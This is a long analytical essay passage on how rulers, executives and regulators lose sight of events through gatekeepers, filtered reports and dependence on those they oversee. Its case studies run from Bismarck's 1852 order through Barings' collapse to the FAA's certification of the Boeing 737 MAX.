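The dates help to reconcile the two pictures. In his work on Merovingian politics, Wood accepts that the kings had no significant authority from 719 onwards, which makes Einhard roughly right about the dynasty's last thirty years. Before that, Wood finds several strong kings, including Clovis II, his son Childeric II and, in the next generation, Childebert III. On his account, the label "do-nothing kings", which later writers often apply to every Merovingian king after 639, is wrong for much of the eighty years before 719.

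Even for the last thirty years, lack of knowledge explains little of the kings' weakness. Many later Merovingians came to the throne as children, and a child cannot judge a report however complete it is. If Einhard is roughly right that the king had only one poor estate, the kings had also lost the land that would have paid for armed followers. The mayors had armies, and in 687 Pippin of Herstal, mayor of the eastern Frankish kingdom, defeated the western kingdom in battle. Another warlord, Eudo, handed King Chilperic II over to Pippin's son Charles Martel, who later ruled from 737 to 741 without appointing a king. Chilperic could have known everything about his kingdom and still been passed from one warlord to another. Control of access to the king may have helped the mayors earlier, but the surviving evidence does not show it.

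### Bismarck and the order of 1852

Prussia put control of access into a written rule. On 8 September 1852 King Frederick William IV sent his ministers an order, which the Halle newspaper *Der Courier* printed eight days later. It gave the minister-president, the head of the government, three powers over the other ministers' dealings with the king:

- A minister had to reach an understanding with the minister-president before taking any important administrative step.
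- If the step needed the king's approval, the minister's report went first to the minister-president, who passed it on with his own remarks.
- A minister who wanted to speak to the king in person had to give the minister-president enough notice to attend.

The order exempted the war minister's regular audiences. Its stated purpose was to give the king one minister with an overview of the whole administration, who could keep policy consistent and explain any important measure when asked.

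The order did not let the minister-president suppress a report or refuse an audience. But a minister who thinks the minister-president is making a mistake will be less willing to tell the king so with the minister-president in the room. Each report also arrived with the minister-president's comments, and the order gave the minister no right to answer them. Of the channels the order mentions, only the war minister's regular audiences stayed independent.

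Otto von Bismarck became minister-president in 1862 and held the order about ministers' audiences with the king in reserve for almost thirty years. In *Bismarck's Letter of Resignation* (1890), he claimed that he had never needed to use it with his colleagues, because it was enough that the order existed and that everybody knew he had the confidence of the two previous emperors. Ministers went along with Bismarck because they expected the king to back him, and the order added little to his authority.

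The arrangement served William I well. He had called on Bismarck as a last hope in a bitter struggle with parliament, and in 1871 he became the first emperor of a united Germany. He gained more by depending on an adviser far abler than himself than he plausibly could have by supervising him closely, which suggests that such dependence is not always simply a loss. Nothing in the order or the letter suggests that he was badly informed about what mattered to him.

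William II came to the throne in June 1888, aged 29. After a wave of strikes, he hoped to begin his reign with social reform and without bloodshed, while Bismarck was ready for a confrontation with the Social Democrats and hoped that a domestic crisis would make him indispensable. William I's trust in Bismarck had been reasonable because the two men shared interests. Bismarck had stayed much the same, but the new emperor did not share those interests.

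The young emperor, William II, began to deal with ministers directly. Bismarck revived the order of 1852 to stop him, and on 15 March 1890 William told him to draft its repeal. Bismarck refused and resigned three days later. In his resignation letter, Bismarck made a serious case for the order, arguing that if each minister can get instructions from the monarch without consulting the others, the government cannot follow a single policy and nobody can answer for the result. He said all his colleagues agreed.

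The letter still served Bismarck's own interests. He wanted a text he could publish later, and a quarrel about constitutional principle made a better story than one about his own position. Abrams gives other causes for his fall. The immediate cause was his apparent plan to provoke a constitutional crisis over the renewal of the laws against socialists. The underlying causes were his outdated policies and his inability to imagine Germany without himself in charge. William had already asked for his resignation twice. The ministers, including some who had worked with Bismarck for years, took the emperor's side.

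Bismarck had not always kept information from William. In *The Kaiser vs. Bismarck*, a volume of his memoirs, he recalls obtaining permission in 1886 for the prince to read Foreign Office papers, at the prince's request. He may have thought of this as training, but it also let the future emperor see some of the material Bismarck worked from.

William II did not become a better judge of events after he got rid of Bismarck as gatekeeper. In the Jameson Raid at the end of 1895, a British-led force invaded the Transvaal, a Boer republic in southern Africa. Eley (2018) writes that William's wish to give the Transvaal practical help ignored all diplomatic and strategic reality, and quotes an account in which even his ministers and military aides were aghast. William had just argued so violently with his war minister that the minister thought him mentally unbalanced. He had direct access to his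 ministers and officers but still failed at comprehension and projection. His temperament probably explains more of this than Bismarck's absence does, but the episode counts against the idea that removing a gatekeeper is enough for a ruler to see clearly.

William also relied on intermediaries. In March 1890, General von Hahnke and Hermann von Lucanus, the heads of his military and civil cabinets, conveyed the news that he would accept Bismarck's resignation. Both cabinets were the monarch's own offices. The civil cabinet passed papers between the ruler and the ministries, and its direct access to him gave it influence of its own.

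### How far the three courts can be compared

Each of these gatekeepers began by doing useful work. The mayors ran a large household, the Grand Council kept the records that Yongzheng neglected, and the 1852 order gave a Prussian king one minister who could explain the whole government. The rulers or their predecessors had created the posts. A ruler who wanted to take back control would have had to do the work or find someone else to do it, and the replacement would soon have been in the same position.

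The people who controlled access also influenced what historians can learn about it. The Grand Council supervised an office that published histories of the dynasty's wars and could approve, gloss or suppress the documents considered for them. The council did not appear in the official statutes until 1818, nearly a century after it began. Bartlett could test the older accounts only after the archives in Beijing and Taipei became available, and she found that some of the recollections scholars had relied on were partly wrong or even misleading. The most vivid account of the Merovingians comes from the victors' side, and the most vivid account of the quarrel of 1890 comes from a man preparing his own defence.

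All three cases are incomplete evidence that a ruler loses his grasp of events when advisers control access. In China the mechanism is well documented, but nobody has measured what Qianlong knew, so the loss is inferred from short replies and rare refusals. Among the Franks, the ruler's loss of power is beyond doubt after 719, but armies and child kings are enough to explain it. In Prussia the written rule was not used during the years when Bismarck was strongest, and he had not taken over from the ruler, since he lost his post within days when a new emperor turned against him.

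These courts are also famous because things ended badly for someone. Many ministers must have filtered a king's papers for decades without a scandal, a deposition or a dismissal, and few people write about them. If Bismarck had retired when William I died in 1888, he might have been one of them, and the order of 1852 would be known mainly to historians of Prussian administration.

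## How reports lose content on the way up

A principal can lose sight of events even when no chamberlain or minister controls who can speak to them. In a large organisation, news passes through several managers before it reaches the top, and each of them shortens it. They have good reason to, since nobody at the top could read everything. But each manager leaves something out, and the omissions accumulate from one level to the next.

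### A fixed share at every level

Gordon Tullock, an American economist, argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) that the structure of a large organisation affects how information travels through it, and that politicians should not ask an agency to do more than this allows. Oliver Williamson put a related idea into a formula in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), where he tried to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Managers' wages can't explain it if they rise only in proportion to the size of the firm. Williamson argued instead that people have limited attention and communicate imperfectly, so only a fixed share of a superior's control survives each level of management.

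The same multiplication applies to information travelling upwards. If a share r of a report's content survives each handover, rⁿ survives n handovers. If 90% survives each handover, about 59% (0.9⁵) is left after five. Condensing a report counts as a handover, even when an AI is summarising its own work.

Williamson's share stays constant over time. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, let the quality of communication between levels change, and used a simulation to argue that every hierarchy eventually and permanently loses control. The simulation can show only that this follows from its assumptions. The share also depends on what people are reporting. A sales total can pass through five managers unchanged, but the first manager may leave out most of an explanation of why customers are leaving.

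### When bad news is likelier to disappear

If managers drop good and bad news at the same rate, the principal knows less but still has a fair picture. A domain that is half in trouble still looks half in trouble. The picture becomes misleading when they drop one kind more often than the other.

Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), stressed how much an official's promotion and salary depend on his superiors. Such an official has more to gain from reporting his successes than from reporting his problems. Suppose all good news gets through but only 70% of bad news survives each handover. After five handovers, 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the bad news is left. If the domain is half good and half bad, the principal hears 50 pieces of good news for every 8.4 pieces of bad, and the domain looks about 86% good.

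| Handovers | Left if 90% of all news survives each time | Left if 70% of bad news survives each time | How good a half-bad domain looks if only bad news gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 59% |
| 3 | 73% | 34% | 74% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% | 86% |
| 7 | 48% | 8% | 92% |

Nobody in this example has to lie. A manager who hears of ten problems and reports seven may have fixed one of the others and thought the remaining two too small to mention. The filtering also makes changes look smaller. If the domain falls from 80% good to 50% good, the principal sees a drop from 96% to 86%, which she could easily mistake for an ordinary bad year.

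### Correcting for a known bias

An experienced principal knows that subordinates play down problems and can allow for it. If she hears of 17 problems and knows that only 17% reach her, she can estimate that about 100 problems occurred. This works well enough for common, similar events such as late deliveries, especially if she can occasionally check the reports against the facts.

But she has to know the rate quite accurately, because any error in it also compounds with each handover. If she thinks 80% of bad news survives each handover when the true figure is 70%, she will conclude that 34% of the domain is bad when 50% is.

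The share of problems that survives each handover can also change without her knowledge, and it is likely to fall when things go wrong and people have more to hide. Suppose there are five handovers, and the number of problems doubles from 100 to 200 while the share that survives each one drops from 70% to 60%. She used to hear of 17 problems and now hears of 16. If she applied her usual correction, she would conclude that things had improved slightly.

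The correction hardly helps with a single disaster. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that one of her divisions is hiding a ruinous loss. If news of such a loss has only a 17% chance of reaching her, hearing nothing should lower her estimate only to about 8.5%. Multiplying zero reports by any factor still gives zero, and a correct estimate of how many problems she isn't hearing about won't tell her which they are. Subordinates may also learn that she discounts what they say and exaggerate to make up for it. To keep her correction accurate, she needs an independent channel that shows her some of the original facts.

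### Why subordinates report what the boss already thinks

Subordinates also tend to shade their reports towards what the superior already believes, whether the news is good or bad. Canice Prendergast, in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), showed that this can happen when the superior is honestly trying to reward hard work.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the basic model. A boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough idea of it. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate will be. The boss wants to reward accuracy, but if nobody will ever find out the true number, she can judge his estimate only by how close it is to hers. This works as long as he doesn't know what she thinks, because both estimates tend towards the truth and his best way to agree with her is to find the true number. Once he has some idea of her estimate, he can get closer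 to it by adjusting his own in that direction.

Suppose a minister privately expects a bridge to take 10 months to build, and an engineer's survey suggests 16. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best guess is 13. But the engineer has heard what the minister thinks, so he reports 12. She takes this for an independent estimate, averages it with her own and plans for 11. She has counted her own opinion twice, and she is now more confident because an expert roughly agreed with her. She could correct for this if she knew exactly how far the engineer had moved his estimate toward hers, but the size of that shift depends on what he had heard.

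Prendergast found that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort from its workers in order to keep them honest. Workers' wish to conform also tends to centralise decisions, so a boss surrounded by yes-men may decide more things herself, with less information.

### The sorcery scare of 1768

The Qianlong emperor suffered from both kinds of distortion within a few months. Jeremiah Jenne, in *Philip Kuhn* (2024), summarises Kuhn's history of the episode, *Soulstealers* (1990). In 1768 rumours spread south of the Yangtze that sorcerers were stealing people's vital essence, most notably by clipping the end of a man's queue, the long braid that Chinese men wore. Few local officials believed the rumours. Officials could be punished for failing to report or prosecute a crime, but they were often better off ignoring it. They passed the news up only when the public began to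 panic, and the emperor was shocked that it had taken so long to reach him. Palace memorials, the private letters that bypassed the ministries, did not help when a governor chose not to write.

The emperor also thought his officials had missed the political meaning of the queue. The Qing had forced Chinese men to wear it, on pain of death, as a sign of submission to the dynasty, and a man who cut off his own was declaring himself a rebel. The emperor therefore suspected sedition, and in his darkest moments he wondered whether his officials were tacitly colluding with it. Kuhn argues that the emperor's real target was the bureaucracy.

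He took over the investigation and pressed his officials for results. They arrested dozens of people and interrogated them under torture, including with a press that crushed the ankles, and some confessed. Wandering monks and beggars were easy suspects because nobody in the district knew them. Officials had reported nothing when that was safer, and they reported sorcerers once he demanded results, so their reports depended little on whether any sorcerers existed.

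Confessions of this kind are almost no evidence of guilt. Suppose one suspect in a hundred is guilty, and torture makes 95% of the guilty and 80% of the innocent confess. A confession then raises the chance of guilt from 1% to about 1.2%. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever torture makes the innocent confess nearly as often as the guilty. The emperor would have learned little more about who was guilty by ordering more interrogations.

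Nobody ever proved any of the rumours true. Most of the key witnesses turned out to be unreliable, and the campaign petered out after a few months, by which time several of the accused had died or suffered permanent injury. The officials who had dismissed the sorcery as superstition were apparently right, but by keeping quiet they had withheld news of a real panic along with a false explanation for it. When the emperor demanded more information, he got detailed evidence for the false explanation, which for a while probably left him worse informed about the supposed plot than if he had asked for nothing.

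He learned how slowly his officials reported trouble. He also came to question testimony that prisoners gave while interrogators were breaking their ankles, so he was not completely taken in. But he had made very plain what he expected to find, and after that he could not easily tell whether his officials had discovered something or were repeating his expectations back to him.

### What London believed about Nick Leeson

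The executives of Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, made nearly the opposite mistake by asking very little about suspiciously good news.

Nick Leeson joined Barings' futures subsidiary in Singapore in 1992 as general manager and head trader. The bank authorised him to carry out client orders and to do what it called *switching*. Some contracts, such as futures on the Nikkei index of Japanese shares, traded in both Singapore and Japan, sometimes at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one at the same moment and reverse both trades when the gap closed. If the market moved, a gain on one contract would offset the loss on the other, so the business carried little risk.

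In fact he bet on which way the markets would move, and he hid the bets in an account numbered 88888. *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws heavily on the official inquiry, explains how he made losses look like profits. He traded between the hidden account and the official ones, then had the settlement staff change the prices in the books. On 20 January 1995, for example, 6,984 contracts passed between two accounts at 18,950 on the exchange floor, but the books recorded an average price of 19,019, which moved ¥240 million of apparent profit into the official account.

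| Period | Profit that Leeson reported | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million loss |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million loss |
| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | £619 million loss |

Leeson also ran the back office, which records and settles trades, so he was both the adviser and the intermediary. This false news therefore didn't have to pass through a long chain of cautious managers. The bank's risk managers passed his figures to the committee that monitored market risk, and his trades appeared to carry none.

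Managers in London thought Leeson was a "turbo arbitrageur" and proposed a 1994 bonus of US$720,000. Peter Baring, the chairman, told the inquiry that he had found the earnings "pleasantly surprising". He and his colleagues assumed that most of the switching profit came from Nikkei contracts, but even Leeson's own false figures showed about five-sixths of it coming from Japanese government bonds. Leeson's two immediate superiors in London attributed the profits to good communication between the bank's offices and a large flow of client orders. Andrew Tuckey, the deputy chairman, recalled the discussion as "if we can do it, can't somebody else do it?" This was a good question, since larger rivals had noticed no such opportunity, but Tuckey went on to ask how Barings could protect its position rather than whether the profits were real.

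### The signals that reached London

Leeson could falsify his profits but not his need for cash. A futures exchange makes traders deposit money, called *margin*, to cover possible losses, and he could get enough of it only from Barings. By the end of December 1994 London and Tokyo had sent Singapore US$354 million, and in the next two months they sent another US$835 million. The total came to £742 million, more than twice the bank's capital, as Jonathan Davis noted in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* (1995).

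The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision investigated the collapse and reported its findings that July in *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, summarised them for the House of Commons (Hansard, 1995). Barings' London office had sent the money without an independent check or any attempt to match it to known trades. Managers generally believed they were lending it to clients, and so had lent more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans.

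Several people further down noticed that something was wrong. From November 1994 the Singapore office usually asked for margin in a round sum, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Two unrelated sets of trades would almost never need the same amount. David Hughes, who managed the treasury department, remembered saying "this cannot be right". Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, distrusted the figures enough to visit Singapore twice in February, but he "put it down to poor book-keeping and sloppy treasury management". That month a senior settlements clerk, Tony Railton, found that staff in Singapore started from the total and made up the parts to fit.

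Other warnings met with similar explanations. In August 1994 the bank's internal auditors called Leeson's control of both trading and settlement "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four of his duties. A senior manager in Singapore promised that this would happen, but Leeson kept all four. On 11 January 1995 the Singapore exchange complained in writing about a shortfall of more than US$100 million in account 88888. The same manager let Leeson draft the reply, and London's operational heads received no copy. On 27 January the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, asked about Barings' large positions. Managers dismissed such concerns because they believed that each position was offset by an equal and opposite one. On 13 February, according to The Independent, the head of group risk control attributed a US$75 million discrepancy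 to an "operational error".

### Why nobody acted on them

The bank's belief about switching could explain nearly every warning sign. Executives who expected large volumes, profits and calls for cash saw nothing odd when they appeared. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) points out that the authorised business was excellent camouflage. It involved huge but supposedly riskless positions in two countries and across four subsidiaries, which Barings treated sometimes as clients and sometimes as part of the bank. London's senior managers did not seem to understand how much margin such trades required.

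The belief could not explain why a nearly riskless trade made so much money. An executive needed only to know that high returns normally come with high risk to notice this. London could then have confirmed the suspicion without Leeson's help by running the standard margin program, which would have shown that he was asking for far more than his reported trades required. As at Centro, the people in charge had the facts but did not put them together.

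It was unclear who at Barings was responsible for supervising Nick Leeson's trading. Leeson reported to local managers in Singapore for some purposes and to product heads elsewhere for others. His two supervisors in Singapore said they did not feel responsible for his operations. Mary Walz in London and Fernando Gueler in Tokyo each thought the other was watching his daily trading. Hawes, Hughes and Railton could see that the cash requests made no sense, but they did not run the trading business. The executives who did run it had little reason to look for bad news. Gordon Brown, then an opposition politician, told Parliament that, according to the report on the bank's collapse, senior executives' pay throughout the bank depended heavily on derivatives profits.

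Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance ministry took a harsher view than "nobody could interpret the signals". They described "institutional incompetence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*. An inquiry report quoted by The Independent says that the managers could have stayed ignorant of account 88888 only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth". Leeson had a consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London in July 1992, but it still appeared in another file that Singapore sent, which nobody analysed. Incompetence and wilful blindness are hard to tell apart from outside, but in either case more reports from Singapore would not have helped unless somebody in London had been able and willing to question them.

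Justice Jonathan Parker of the English High Court ruled in *In Re Barings Plc* (1998) that directors must understand the business they delegate. The Australian court later ruled similarly in the Centro case.

A careful check at the end of 1994 might have saved Barings. By then Leeson had lost a little over £200 million, and the bank had about £350 million of capital. An earthquake struck Kobe on 17 January 1995, and Leeson bought more and more Nikkei futures as Japanese shares fell. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought the total to £927 million.

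## Regulators and politicians who depend on those they oversee

Managers at Barings could have exposed Nick Leeson's losses by running a standard margin program. Government overseers often have no such simple check, because the people they supervise know much more about the subject than they do. A minister relies on career officials to explain what a policy will do, and those officials may rely on the companies they regulate.

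### Weber on rulers and officials

In "Bureaucracy", an essay in the English collection *From Max Weber* (1946), the German sociologist Max Weber compared the political master of a trained civil service to a dilettante facing an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a hereditary king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums, even if they could dismiss their officials.

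Officials protect their advantage with secrecy. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals have to hide some things from rivals, but argued that officials hide far more than they need to. Prussian officials generally published only statistics that could not harm their plans, and the Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script. Officials also resist when a parliament tries to learn about their work from its own experts or from interest groups.

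On this view an absolute monarch is weaker than a constitutional one, because he gets all his information from his officials, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism of them. Weber cites Frederick the Great, who ruled Prussia from 1740 to 1786. Frederick issued scornful decrees abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur. The Russian tsars gained little from having ministries that competed with one another. The ministries bombarded one another with long memoranda, and the tsar lacked the expertise to deal with them.

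Frederick's failure over serfdom had causes besides ignorance. Prussian nobles owned the land the serfs worked and supplied many of the army's officers, so the king had good reason not to confront them. Officials who ignore an order also need some protection from the consequences, and knowing more than their ruler does not always provide it.

Weber himself warned that being indispensable does not make anyone powerful. If it did, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. He also noted that a monarch could easily replace an awkward official, because plenty of ambitious candidates were waiting for promotion. William II dismissed Bismarck even though Bismarck knew more about government than he did.

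*Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that Weber wrote his longer text on bureaucracy between 1910 and 1914 and never finished it. It stresses that he was describing an *ideal type*, a deliberately simplified model to compare real cases with. His examples illustrate the argument without testing it, and he left open whether officials were gaining power everywhere.

Weber thought that only businesses knew more than officials, and only in their own field. A firm that miscalculates may go bankrupt, while an official who publishes a wrong statistic loses nothing. Firms also keep their secrets more safely than ministries do. As a result, Weber wrote, state measures to steer the economy often go wrong or have no effect. A regulator may therefore know more than the minister they advise but less than the companies they deal with.

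### Three routes to capture

A regulator in this position is at risk of *capture*, the steering of an overseer's decisions towards the interests of those it oversees. Capture can come about in three ways:

- *Shared interest.* The overseer gains by pleasing the industry. An official may hope for a job there, or a politician may want its donations.
- *Shared outlook.* The overseer comes to see things as the industry does. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and thinks it likeliest when regulators identify with people in the industry, look up to them or meet them often.
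- *Dependence for information.* The overseer may be honest and sceptical but can judge the industry only with facts and explanations that the industry supplies.

Each of these needs a different remedy. A ban on moving to industry jobs may discourage favours, but it won't help an official whose only source of data is the industry.

The American legal scholar Wendy Wagner described one form of dependence in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). *Information capture*, in her sense, means gaining control over a regulator's decisions through excessive information and the burden of processing it. A US agency that proposes a rule must invite comments and respond to the important ones, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignores them. Anyone can send as much as they like, so a company can submit thousands of pages of accurate technical material that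 the agency's staff must work through. Groups with less money cannot keep up and drop out, so the staff hear mostly from the industry. The staff may also negotiate with companies before publishing a proposal, to avoid trouble later.

A company can swamp a regulator this way without meaning to, because its lawyers have good reason to put every possible objection on the record. This makes it hard to tell information capture from ordinary thoroughness.

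In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people allege capture too readily, often with no evidence except that an industry liked a decision. They ask an accuser to say what the public interest required, clearly enough for others to dispute it, and to show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good.

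Their standard for capture requires intent, so a regulator can fail to understand what it approves without being captured. Such a regulator has still lost sight of its domain, and the public may suffer as much as it would under capture.

### How the FAA delegates to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-built airliner before an airline can fly it. US law lets the agency delegate much of this work to employees of the manufacturer. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, led several official bodies to examine this delegation. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave a detailed account in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific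 Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

A manufacturer submits certification plans that set out how it will show that each part of the design meets the regulations. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. For delegated work, Boeing employees known as *authorised representatives* check the design on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing still pays and supervises them. The FAA is supposed to keep anything new or critical to safety for its own engineers.

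Before 2005, the FAA appointed individual company engineers as its representatives, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the current system, which began that year, Boeing appointed the representatives, and its managers passed the representatives' questions on to the FAA. This spared the agency's specialists many inquiries. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the arrangement also stopped representatives from raising concerns freely.

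The panel counted 45 FAA staff in the office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, more than 60 for each FAA engineer. Two technical staff covered each aircraft programme, and some were new to the work. The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

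Auditors had already noticed that the FAA was losing its understanding of the work it delegated. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the agency's checks on this work often found paperwork errors rather than faults that could endanger an aircraft. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, its staff unions warned managers that inspections after certification would probably miss unsafe features.

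### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

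Boeing had fitted a more cautious version to a military tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once each time it activated, and a pilot could override it by pulling back on the stick.

Boeing told the FAA about MCAS by name and sometimes described it as new. But in June 2013 a group of Boeing employees agreed to present it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function called speed trim. According to their minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative approved the plan. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which appealed to airlines.

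The description was technically correct, because MCAS is part of the speed trim system. The inspector general found that the FAA's engineers did not examine MCAS in detail because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

Boeing soon widened those conditions. MCAS was originally designed to activate only at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at low speed and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA's training specialists to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. They agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and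 Infrastructure could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

Several groups of people were in a position to understand the risk, but each had only part of the information:

| Group | Its task | What it knew before the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| FAA test pilots | Checking how the aircraft handled | They knew of the redesign from test flights but did not tell other FAA offices |
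| FAA office overseeing Boeing | Supervising delegated work | It did not know of the redesign, and Boeing had not updated the certification plans |
| FAA training specialists | Deciding what pilots must learn | They did not know of the redesign |
| Some of Boeing's authorised representatives | Checking designs for the FAA | They knew of particular risks but raised them only inside Boeing |

In December 2015 one representative asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could cause trouble. In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design violated no requirement. Several representatives also knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots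 respond within four seconds. None of this reached the FAA, and no rule required anyone to report it.

The FAA also gave up its best chance to understand MCAS as a whole. In 2015 it had decided to keep responsibility for approving the stabiliser's safety analysis, which covered MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted Boeing's latest version and delegated final approval to the company. In January 2017 it rejected a second safety analysis related to MCAS because some information needed correcting, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft on 8 March.

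On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, again after a false sensor reading, and killed 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

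Both crashes had causes besides the FAA's ignorance. The day before the Lion Air accident, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what to do, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

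The international panel believed that FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had fully understood MCAS. This is plausible, but close attention had not prevented an earlier failure. In 2007 the FAA set nine special conditions for the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787 because it knew they were a fire risk. In January 2013 batteries on two of the aircraft still caught fire or gave off smoke, and the agency grounded the fleet.

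After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS. In a draft report, they noted gaps in what the company had told them but found no breach of the rules. They also concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the whole system from Boeing's safety assessment.

### Whether Boeing captured the FAA

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the FAA's weak oversight resulted from "regulatory capture", and found some evidence of all three routes.

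Boeing's representatives had an obvious reason to please the company that paid them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Evidence about the FAA's own motives is less direct. Its managers sometimes overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour, for example on lightning protection for the 787. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, many said that senior leaders cared too much about the industry's commercial goals, but only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

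Managers who side with a company may share its outlook, or they may have found its argument better. The committee thought both organisations had grown complacent after years of safe flying and had come to treat compliance with the rules as proof of safety. This resembles what Kwak describes, but it could also develop in an agency that kept its distance from the industry.

Dependence for information is the best documented of the three. One FAA employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". But MCAS does not fit Wagner's account very well, because the FAA's engineers received too little detail about the software rather than too much, and it was scattered among offices that did not share what they knew. An agency with more staff might have coped better with a flood of documents, but it would still have missed the problem with MCAS if nobody was responsible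 for putting the information together.

Carpenter and Moss's requirements are easier to meet for particular decisions than for the agency as a whole. The public clearly wanted an aircraft that a single faulty sensor could not bring down. The June 2013 minutes show that some Boeing employees wanted to avoid closer scrutiny, and the FAA did not look closely. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

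The FAA's growing reliance on delegation is weaker evidence of capture. Boeing benefited from it, but an agency with 24 engineers to cover five aircraft programmes would probably have delegated heavily even if Boeing had never asked.

### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know the product best. To check everything itself, the FAA would have to hire and train a second set of engineers who knew each aircraft almost as well, and persuade them to stay on government pay.

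US airlines also became much safer while the FAA delegated most of this work. In 2018 the agency reported that fatalities per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018 US carriers made roughly 90 million flights, with one passenger death. That record excludes both MAX crashes, which happened abroad. It also reflects better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control, and many of the aircraft were older designs that the FAA had certified under earlier arrangements. The record shows that extensive delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but it is weaker evidence of how well the FAA can judge an unfamiliar design.

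A former Boeing engineer who worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the older one had kept representatives honest, because they knew they would lose their livelihood if they stopped deciding as the FAA would. Company engineers did the checking under both systems, so if he is right, delegation did less harm than the engineers' loss of direct contact with the agency. The international panel recommended that the FAA's own staff take a larger part in safety-critical work and that representatives be able to speak to them without fear of punishment, but it did not ask the agency to stop delegating.

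### What has changed since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, including worrying results that nobody asked for. The FAA approves individual representatives, who can contact its staff directly. Before it delegates work on a new or critical feature, the agency must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

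In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated powers for three years instead of the usual five. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight, because Boeing workers had not reinstalled the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and sent more inspectors into the factories.

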